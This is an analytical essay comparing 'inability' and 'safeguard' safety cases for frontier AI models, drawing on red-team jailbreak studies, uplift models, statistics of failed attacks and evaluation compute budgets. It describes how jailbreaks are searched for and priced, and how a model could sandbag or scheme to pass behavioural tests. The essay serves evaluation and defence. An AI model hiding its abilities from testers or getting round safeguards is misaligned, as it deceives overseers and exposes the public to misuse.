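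Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, so the scores may not reflect how well each company tests in practice. But the low scores for outside replication are a problem however well a company tests. Testers who can try the same tasks with the same access are the people most likely to notice if a developer's elicitation is poor, as METR's result for Sonnet 3.6 suggests.

### An outside review of an inability case

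Google DeepMind has published a much more explicit inability argument, though it concerns the model's own conduct rather than misuse by people. In a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind claims that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. Gemini did badly on tests of each.

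*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of DeepMind's argument that took about four person-months. For each result, the reviewers asked whether it would be more likely if the model lacked the ability than if the model had it. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show the behaviours the tests measured, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities that would matter in actual use.

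Their reasons would apply to many tests of ability. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing, which was whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish a task. A model might also fail them because it stops too early or handles tools badly. The software around a deployed model may provide memory or information that the tests left out. Misuse tests can go wrong in the same ways. Meta's test, for example, left out the debugger.

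Barrett and colleagues also object more generally that a test of behaviour records what a model did, so it can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it and doesn't use it. They add that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing behaviour alone. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) is less sweeping about tests for harmful behaviour, concluding that clean results can be strong evidence against frequent harms but that current benchmarks are far too small to rule out rare, catastrophic ones.

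In *What Lies Beyond Perception* (October 2026), Mahran calls the lower-bound argument "a commonplace" of AI evaluation and extends it with a proof about models that hide what they can do (sandbagging). If a model notices every difference between inputs that its evaluator notices, and knows how the evaluator perceives them, it can answer exactly as a weaker model would. No test of its behaviour will then expose it, however hard the testers try to elicit more. An inability claim based only on behaviour must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. The proof shows that sandbagging could defeat these tests in principle, but it doesn't consider whether a real model could work out such a perfect imitation.

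### Testers only have to beat attackers

For misuse, defenders of inability claims have a good reply. Testers only need to get more out of a model than any attacker will, not find the upper bound of what it can do. They also start with large advantages, because they can use a helpful-only model and train it on the dangerous task, while the public gets a monitored service that refuses dangerous requests. They can also leave a margin of safety.

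Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this. They write that, for misuse, developers may be able to justify assuming that testers have adequately elicited a model's abilities if testers have this kind of access and attackers don't. They are much more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own, because a system might use abilities that no human knows how to bring out. Even for misuse, they thought in 2024 that existing evaluations were extremely likely to overlook important threats or fail to bring out the model's full abilities.

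In the Naptime example, Meta's test fell short even of the lower standard, since attackers can give a model a debugger and let it try ten times. But Glazunov and Brand were specialists who had been working on their system since mid-2023, and an amateur might not have got the same results. The gap between their results and Meta's would have refuted an inability claim about professional hackers, but a claim about amateurs could still have held.

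The reply is weakest when attackers have the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it and build tools for it, so attackers have nearly the same access as testers. When Wallace and colleagues simulated attacks on gpt-oss, their advantage over real attackers was skill and computing power, not better access, so a developer with less of either would have had a weaker argument.

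Theft of the model's weights has the same effect. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out, a safety case that relies on testers having access that users lack also relies on nobody stealing them. Unless the testers have allowed for what a thief could do with a stolen copy, an inability claim depends on the developer's security, just as a safeguard claim does.

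A government may also be able to outdo the testers. It may have comparable money and expertise, and outsiders can't easily judge how good its specialists are because it keeps that information secret. Barnett and Thiergart thought that governments might not bother with a model that did no better than their own staff, but expected this to change if a model exceeded human ability or made attacks cheap enough to automate on a large scale. In cybersecurity, the leading models of late 2026 probably give governments enough reason to try. Governments are also the attackers most likely to succeed in stealing the weights, so a developer can't treat theft separately from the risk that an attacker will outdo its testers.

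Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They would halt development if the justifications are inadequate, even when no test has found a dangerous ability. They don't recommend relying on safeguards instead, and they admit they have no adequate answer to how developers should ensure AI systems are safe.

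## The case for crediting safeguards once their cost to defeat is measured

People who defend safeguard claims reply that a developer can measure attacker effort by paying skilled people to attack the safeguards and timing them. If breaking through takes longer than most would-be attackers will spend, the safeguards have lowered the risk, even though a determined few may still succeed.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a full argument for an imaginary developer. The developer has found in testing that its model could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm, so it can't make an inability claim. It claims instead that its safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold T, which could be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money.

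Some of the paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains why the argument needs a threshold. A developer who finds that a jailbreak takes a week of work still doesn't know whether a week is long enough.

The paper's attackers are novices, meaning people who act alone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The paper counts an effort as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

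### Timing the attackers

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each step towards causing the harm. A red team then tries to get the protected model to fulfil them, and the testers can use any order, any wording and as many conversations as they like. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had got the model to fulfil after a given time.

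The curves are useful only if the testers are at least as good at evading safeguards as the novices they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors for this skill, pay them bonuses for success and drop those who do much worse than the others. Testers should own no shares in the company, because a shareholder gains if the model looks safe enough to release. Testers may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could. The safeguards' developers don't see the test requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them.

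The developer needs to handle account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust this figure for illegal methods, which the developer can't ask testers to try.

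Repairs raise a similar problem. The hypothetical developer retrains its filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in that time, but a real attacker would have laboratory work to do between questions. The paper assumes that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so it has the developer also retrain the filters each time a tester gets answers to three requests.

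Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours that testers worked. Sceptics distrust this step. Clymer and colleagues respond by continuing the tests for as long as the model is in use, so the estimate has to hold for only about a month ahead, which is much easier to defend than a permanent claim.

### From hours to expected harm

An "uplift model" converts these times into an estimate of harm. With or without the AI assistant,

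risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for a novice who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it. (The paper's printed formula for the case without an assistant uses the success curve of the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

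Safeguards appear in the model as a delay. If a novice with an unprotected model makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, then

p<sub>protected</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>unprotected</sub>(r/Q).

Suppose a novice needs 40 answers and can use ten a week. Without safeguards, this takes four weeks. If evading the safeguards adds six weeks, the novice needs ten weeks to reach the same chance of success, and someone willing to work for only eight will give up before then.

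The model needs seven inputs, and most of them are partly or wholly guesses.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year (a) | Expert judgement |
| Damage from a successful attempt (D) | Expert judgement |
| How long novices will persist (f) | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, using tests of the model's abilities |
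| Requests a novice makes per day (Q) | Expert judgement, using tests of the model's abilities |
| Time needed to evade safeguards (E) | Red-team tests, adjusted and extrapolated |

Only the last input comes from attacking the safeguards. Errors in the other inputs have different effects. The number of attempts and the damage multiply the risk in every case, so a mistake in either doesn't change the share of the uplift that safeguards remove. It does affect whether the total is below T, which the decision to release depends on. If the experts underestimate the number of attempts by a factor of ten, that could cancel out a tenfold reduction in risk from better safeguards.

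The model also makes six assumptions, "some of which are false", as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge:

- Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices ask a protected model the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one.
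- They aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues argue that developers can choose cautious versions of all six. For example, they can set the number of useful answers per day to the highest plausible figure. But too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Clymer and colleagues call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than no model.

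Other risk models have only begun to include safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that attackers already have access to the abilities they want, and notes that modelling this access will matter more as safeguards improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reduces its estimates of harm to allow for safeguards, but cautions that the size of these reductions still needs independent audits of how often people evade identity checks, get around monitoring, succeed with jailbreaks or steal the weights.

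### A worked example

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how an imperfect safeguard can still be worth something. Suppose that 100 people a year try to carry out an attack. Without the model, 1% of them succeed. With full access to what the model can do, 5% succeed. The safeguards stop 80 of the 100, who are then no better off than if the model didn't exist, and the other 20 get full help. The expected number of successful attacks is

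(20 × 5%) + (80 × 1%) = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

| Situation | People with full help | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 1.0 |
| Model with working safeguards | 20 | 1.8 |
| Model without safeguards | 100 | 5.0 |
| Published jailbreak that works for everyone | 100 | 5.0 |

The safeguards cut the model's uplift from 4 extra attacks a year to 0.8, but that doesn't make the release acceptable. If each attack killed a thousand people, 0.8 a year would far exceed the one-in-ten-million yearly chance in the sample objective of Buhl and colleagues. The calculation shows how much credit the safeguards deserve, and the developer still has to compare the remaining risk with its threshold.

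If someone publishes a jailbreak and everyone gets through, the expected number returns to 5, the same as without safeguards. The harm then depends on how long the gap stays open. If attempts are spread evenly over the year and the developer repairs the gap after one month, the expected number for the year is about 2.1. If the repair takes six months, it is 3.4. (For simplicity, this assumes unrealistically that each attempt happens on a single day.) News of the jailbreak could also lead more people to try. With another 100 people and no repair, the expected number would be 10.

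### Keeping watch after release

Because one publication can undo months of good test results, the example safety case includes promises about what the developer will do later. The developer won't release a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold. It will keep red-teaming the model after release, with testers following the same forums and black markets as attackers. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer will strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

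Clymer and colleagues tested whether responding within a month is fast enough by simulating a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless. Simulated novices who were already partway through an attempt then progressed as quickly as they would have with an unprotected model. Risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that responded within one month would have been in time.

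The one-month limit is arbitrary and the three months came from example settings, so neither number is a finding about the real world. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers. Its more general lesson is that slow projects give a developer time to react. The method would work much less well for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

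The argument also assumes that the safeguards stay switched on, which isn't guaranteed even at a company that takes them seriously. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that its biological weapons filters had not run for eleven months on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and outside vendors had vetted them, in many cases without screening that could stop even low-level attackers. A red team can carefully measure the effort needed to defeat a filter, but people whose messages never pass through the filter don't need to make that effort.

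### Why bans and repairs count

Supporters of safeguard claims prefer several layers of defence because they expect each one to fail sometimes. The imaginary developer trains its model to refuse, checks users' identities, and runs one filter on requests and another on answers. It suspends and then bans suspicious accounts, reports the worst cases to the authorities, pays people who report jailbreaks, and fixes the flaws they find.

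In the worked example, suppose the developer adds a second layer that stops half of the 20 people who got past the first. Ten people now get full help, and the expected number of successes falls from 1.8 to 1.4. But the second layer helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first's, because otherwise whatever defeats the first also defeats the second.

The claim should include bans and repairs because they make a jailbreak harder to find and shorten the time it works. A filter that blocks 99 attempts out of 100 is a weak obstacle if the attacker can keep trying without penalty. The same filter is much harder to beat if every few failures lead to a ban and each new account requires another identity check. Repairs matter most when an attacker needs repeated help. Anthropic estimated that an attacker would need dozens of queries over weeks or months for a CBRN weapon, so if a jailbreak stops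 working after a few days, the attacker has to find another.

The drawback of including these measures is that the claim then depends on a company continuing to maintain them. Anthropic accepted this when it introduced its stronger protections. It expected people to discover new jailbreaks and planned to make jailbreaking harder, detect the jailbreaks that occurred and keep improving its defences.

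According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company was paying up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and on average more than 100 people a month were looking for them. Contractors searched the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked access keys, particularly keys from organisations allowed to use models without the filters. Anthropic vetted those organisations by hand. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them, not counting government users on classified networks.

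This is a real layered defence, but it falls short of the one in the safety case in some respects. The bounty hunters worked on only eight biological questions, whereas Clymer and colleagues want requests that represent the whole route to harm. Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, in which slower, more accurate classifiers review past conversations, because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on. In 2025 the company had presented this monitoring as a way to identify jailbreaks in use and measure how often people discovered them, information the uplift model depends on. Anthropic rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". It acknowledged that good test scores don't easily show how much a model would help a real attacker over months, partly because the company doesn't know how skilled such attackers are.

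There is some evidence of bans and repairs working together. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic described operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and said it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These included five cases of biological research with possible weapons uses, and the company banned accounts in response, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The cases show that Anthropic acts on misuse it detects, but people outside the company can't tell from them how much it misses.

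### Attackers with time to spare

Measuring the effort needed to defeat a safeguard helps only if that effort is large enough to deter someone. Whether it is large enough came into dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post published the day of the release, Karnofsky called Anthropic's robustness to jailbreaks a partial success for the earlier policy. It was meant to stop novices from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky was unsure whether it had justified all the work.

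A critic in the online discussion of the post thought even this was too generous, estimating that about ten hours of effort was enough to jailbreak basically any model. Someone serious about building a biological weapon would spend far longer than that on the project, so the critic considered the safeguards a minor inconvenience. The critic agreed that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but argued that such a person needs only a jailbreak for the question at hand.

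One person replied that the critic's evidence concerned a chemical weapon, which the stronger protections didn't cover at the time, and expected that getting similar help with a dangerous pathogen would be much harder. A researcher behind that evidence confirmed the mistake, but added that the same team had later bypassed the biological filters too, with roughly 40 hours of work, and that the problem was fixed after they reported it. Another reply was that an attacker has to send many queries to find a jailbreak, which gives monitoring many chances to detect the attack. Someone else asked whether a novice could tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. The critic accepted that the estimate might be wrong.

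The importance of a ten-hour effort to defeat a safeguard depends on how much help the attacker gets for it. If the help is unlimited, ten hours is trivial, about 1% of a project that takes six months of full-time work. If each ten hours yields only one answer and the attacker needs three dozen, the total is 360 hours, or nine working weeks, with a risk of being banned throughout. Attackers would probably get faster with practice, so the true figure may lie between the two. The uplift model can account for this because E(r) is the time needed for a whole series of requests, not just the first.

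A stronger version of the objection is that the people who get through safeguards may be the most dangerous ones. In the worked example, the 20 who got past were no more capable than the 80 who didn't. If the 20 instead have a 15% chance of success with full help and the 80 have 2.5%, the expected number of successes without safeguards is still 5. With safeguards, it rises from 1.8 to 3.8, because the safeguards have mostly stopped people who were likely to fail anyway. The full uplift model allows for some of this, since the chance of success rises with the time a person invests, but not for differences in skill among novices.

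The two sides also had different attackers in mind. The critic meant a serious project with people who could spend time on jailbreaks. Karnofsky was defending safeguards meant to stop novices, and the safety case of Clymer and colleagues is also limited to novices. One person who replied to the critic conceded that Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks isn't well justified against a group that does its own jailbreaking. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it published when it made Fable 5 available again. A developer could run the uplift model for such a group by assuming more money, skill and patience, but it can't reuse the result it got for novices.

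In its February report, Anthropic relied on safeguards against individuals and small groups with limited resources who wanted known weapons. For better-resourced attackers who wanted to create new weapons, including teams with expert support, it relied on its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help them enough. The only protection it listed for that case was continued monitoring of the model's abilities. The critic's serious project would fall between these two cases if its goal were a known weapon.

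Nobody in the exchange argued that current safeguards would stop a government. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to make models robust against state-backed programmes within about two years unless Anthropic paused development or did something with a similar effect, such as offering its models only in very limited settings.

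## Whether the two claims differ in kind

People who trust only inability claims tend to see them as a different kind of claim. On this view, an inability claim states a fact about the model, while a safeguard claim only reports that nobody has yet tried hard enough. To check this, it helps to write both claims in the same form:

for every strategy s in S with cost(s) ≤ b, performance(s) < T.

Here S is a set of strategies, b is a budget, and T is the level of performance that counts as dangerous. For a model that finds software vulnerabilities, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) suggests T could be a test score, a number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, or high-school level performance.

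In an inability claim, S contains every way of drawing out the model's ability with its safeguards off, including better prompts, tools and further training. In a safeguard claim, S contains every way of getting the same help with the safeguards on, including jailbreaks and new accounts opened after a ban.

An inability claim has to assume that the attacker's budget is limited. Otherwise it would be false of almost any model, because someone with unlimited money could enlarge and retrain even GPT-2 until it was dangerous. Developers recognise this when they decide how hard to test. Stelling and colleagues quote a company policy under which testers should extrapolate their elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers they are worried about. Shah and colleagues similarly aim for the effort that "a motivated bad actor" would make. They admit that a model's results can always be improved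 further, and they leave open how much effort is enough. Inability claims and safeguard claims therefore both depend on attacker effort, although usually only safeguard claims are criticised for it.

### General claims and failed searches

Each claim covers every strategy within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. One successful strategy refutes the claim, but no number of failed ones proves it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes the same asymmetry in computer security. A breach shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, since "we can never observe that something cannot happen". A mathematical proof doesn't fully solve this problem, because it starts from assumptions about what attackers can't do, which a successful attack may show to be wrong.

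Herley's main argument also counts against the strong view that only inability makes a model safe. This view treats inability as a necessary condition of safety, so refuting it would take a dangerous model whose safeguards never fail, and nobody can observe that they never will. Herley's example is a six-character password that worked at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Someone who believes in longer passwords could still reply that somebody will guess it eventually. That prediction becomes testable only with a time limit, just as the prediction that somebody will break a safeguard becomes testable with a budget.

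*Guarantees in Security* (2024) concludes from this problem that security claims should develop as scientific theories do, through counterexamples and revision. This applies equally to claims about what a model can do.

### What a run of failures can show

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

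p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/n when n is large.

The approximation is known as the rule of three.

| Failed attempts by testers | Highest compatible success rate | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

The 95% in the second row follows from the formula. If testers fail on every attempt, their result is compatible with a 95% chance of success for an attacker who tries equally often, no matter how many attempts they made. To be 95% confident that an attacker has no more than a 5% chance of success, testers need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make.

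The attacker also has to recognise a success. Someone who asks for a software exploit can run it to see whether it works, but someone who asks how to grow a pathogen may get a hundred different answers and have no way to tell which is right. This limits what people can get from an unprotected model as well as from a jailbroken one.

Deciding what counts as an attempt matters just as much. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each chosen in light of the last reply, has made only one attempt. A second attempt requires a different person to start again without knowing what the first one learned. By this count, a red-teaming exercise with five separate experts belongs in the first row of the table, however many messages they sent. Fixed lists of prompts also contain fewer independent attempts than prompts, because many of the prompts are variations on one another. By Kaur's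 correction, 100 prompts in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as 29 independent ones, which raises the 3% limit to roughly 10%.

The calculation can also overstate attackers' success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows the success rate to vary between requests. In an extreme case, an average of 3% could mean that an attack always works on three requests in a hundred and never on the rest. Someone who needs an answer to one particular request then has a 3% chance of getting it, even after a hundred tries.

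A count of failures is also hard to interpret unless testers know how often their method succeeds on models that have the ability they are looking for. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have that ability. If a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If prompts from a passive list elicit harm from an unsafe model once in a thousand tries, and from a safe one half as often, about 4,400 prompts would all have to fail to provide as much evidence. If the campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence of safety. Kaur found that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how their methods perform on them. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the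 control will make the method look better than it is.

Some old evidence supports treating the chance of success as constant over time. A *Conference Report* from 1996 describes an experiment by researchers at Chalmers University in which students tried to breach a computer system. The times they needed appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours, as they would if the chance of success per hour were constant. But students attacking one system in the 1990s are weak evidence about professionals attacking an AI model, especially professionals who learn as they go.

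### Turning failures into a cost

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from FAR.AI, use the rule of three to estimate what a universal jailbreak costs when testers have found none. Their imaginary attacker works through a pool of candidate jailbreaks in random order. The attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests in one domain and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Survivors go through a test of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first candidate that works on at least 75% of them. The expected cost is

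price per request × requests tested per candidate × (candidates in the pool ÷ W) × correction for near-duplicates.

W is the sum of every candidate's chance of passing both tests, so it is roughly the number of working jailbreaks in the pool. The last factor increases the effort needed to find one if the successes are all variations on one idea, because an attacker searching at random is then less likely to find that idea.

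When no candidate works, W is close to zero and the cost goes to infinity. Timm and colleagues then replace W with −ln(0.05), which is about 3. If 1,000 random candidates have failed, they assume that up to 3 in 1,000 might work, so the attacker would have to test at least 333 on average. At $40 per test, the lower bound would be about $13,300. The published figure is $14,200.

Timm and colleagues describe this as the least an attacker will have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. But the formula gives an average, and a lucky attacker can spend less. If 3 in 1,000 candidates work, 63% of attackers will find one within 333 tries, and about 9% within 33. We can be 95% confident that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success only if the attacker tries no more than 17 candidates, which would cost about $680 in the example.

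The published bound has other weaknesses. Under its formula, the bound should vary with each model's prices and with whether the attacker screens candidates first, but the report's main results list $14,200 wherever testers found nothing, with or without screening. That figure is probably best read as a common ceiling on what the test could measure. The automated grader also missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. If it missed a third of each jailbreak's successes, one that worked on every biology request would be recorded as working on only 67%, too few to count as universal. The misses can't have been that even, because the same method did find universal biology jailbreaks on an older model, but a recorded count of zero universal jailbreaks is still weaker evidence than it would be with an accurate grader.

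Most importantly, the bound assumes that attackers search as the testers did. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) limits the estimate to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and searches "in this way". On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random candidates (6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 (77%) that an experienced red-teamer had put together from the same building blocks. The models that resisted the random search also resisted the expert's candidates, which is better evidence than the random search alone. But Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which they expect to be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards.

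Claims about what a model cannot do also assume that attackers will use methods similar to the testers'. When Wallace and colleagues failed to make gpt-oss dangerous, they learned what to expect from attackers who train and prompt a model roughly as they did, but someone with a different method might do better.

### Differences that remain

The two claims have the same logical form and rest on the same kind of evidence. They can still differ in how good that evidence is and in what happens when they turn out to be false.

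The biggest practical advantage of inability claims is that their testers can have better access to the model than attackers do. Unless attackers have the weights, an hour of testing a helpful-only model should uncover more than an hour of attacking the public service. People who test safeguards work with much the same product as attackers, apart from small concessions such as getting a warning instead of a ban.

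Inability claims would also be easier to defend if a model's test results improved gradually with effort, because testers could see it approaching the threshold and leave a safety margin. A search for jailbreaks seems more likely to fail for weeks and then suddenly succeed. But test results can also jump, as they did when Project Naptime added one sentence to Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt.

Failed jailbreaks can also warn developers of some safeguard failures before any query has succeeded. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each query, including queries it would nearly always refuse. They used the ten highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. In tests on two Claude models and their base versions, with requests about dangerous chemicals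 and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method works only if later queries resemble the tested ones, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's replies.

Copying weakens both claims. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe, and once someone has published one, the next person can use it with almost no effort. People can share a good prompt, a tool like Naptime or a retrained copy of an open-weight model just as easily. If attackers share what they find, the budget b has to cover their combined effort. For example, if a thousand people each spend ten hours, b has to cover ten thousand hours of searching.

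Safeguard claims, however, are easier to repair than inability claims. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the problem was fixed and the model was available worldwide again on 1 July. When an inability claim fails, the model still has the ability, so the developer has to retrain the model, withdraw it or add safeguards, and adding safeguards means making a safeguard claim instead.

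Repairs have limits, though. Timm and colleagues expect developers to block the exact prompts that circulate widely, but find that the underlying technique often works again in a new form. Repairs also depend on developers acting on the jailbreaks reported to them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that developers dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies.

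Only one of the differences is strictly logical. If nobody can get dangerous help from a model within a budget of b when its safeguards are off, nobody can get it within the same budget when they are on. The inability claim therefore implies the safeguard claim, provided that b and T are the same in both. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model with working safeguards may still be dangerous without them.

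This is why a true inability claim is so useful, but it doesn't make the claim more certain. The inability claim implies the safeguard claim, and a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. So for any given model, budget and threshold, the safeguard claim is at least as likely to be true as the inability claim, and the inability claim takes more evidence to establish. Inability claims may look more secure partly because developers make them about weaker models.

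### When "capability" includes getting past refusals

All of this assumes a clear line between what a model can do and what its safeguards let through. Some definitions of dangerous capability don't draw that line. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) defines it as a model's ability to help an attacker who can only send it queries advance through three stages toward a harmful outcome: acquiring dangerous knowledge, getting past the model's refusals, and obtaining an answer the attacker can act on. By this definition, better safeguards reduce a model's dangerous capability even if it knows just as much.

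Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology. They measured knowledge with 3,773 multiple-choice questions, and defence with five-round conversations in which an automated attacker kept increasing the pressure. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for defence and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. The knowledge scores are evidence about inability claims, and the defence scores are evidence about safeguard claims.

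Filters outside the model also make the scores harder to interpret. Three of the Claude models returned an empty reply in 68% to 79% of conversation turns, apparently because a filter had stopped the answer, and the test scored each empty reply as a refusal. Claude Opus 4's defence score was 89.9 overall but 69.4 in conversations without any empty replies. On a separate measure of expected harm, Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest score of the twelve models when blocked answers counted as harmless, but the highest when Jin and colleagues assumed that those answers would have been as harmful as the ones that got through. An AI judge produced these scores and graded more generously than human experts, so the models' rankings are more reliable than their exact scores.

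Jin and colleagues warn that a developer can improve such scores with a filter "without reducing underlying capability", and they report the three stages separately instead of adding them up. A developer that used their definition to call a well-filtered model "incapable" would actually be making a safeguard claim.

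## How much more ability appears when testers try harder

Even with every safeguard off, a model's score depends on how long testers let it work. Testers measure that work in tokens, which are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes. A model that works step by step with tools keeps rereading what it has already done, so one attempt at a hard task can use millions of tokens. Testers usually limit the number of tokens to save money, and a model that reaches the limit before finishing fails the task.

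### Larger computing budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits and recorded how scores changed. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five sets of tasks and added AISI's earlier results from two sets of cyber tasks, for a total of twelve models. In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the attempts, the model learned after each answer whether that answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been saved.

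The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the usual limit to the much higher one. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, assuming the gain was spread evenly.

| Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
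| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The seemingly negligible gain on TerminalBench may understate what a larger increase in the limit would achieve, because the limit rose by little more than a third and all six models were still improving when they reached it. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

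AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a much larger gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, but it measures from 1 million tokens, well below the usual limits. A reported gain therefore means little unless testers state both the starting and ending token limits.

The effect is clearest in cybersecurity. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on these tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

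AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the leading models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The evidence is firmer for another recent model, whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks. With the 2.5 million limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, and without the limit it also solved the sixth every time.

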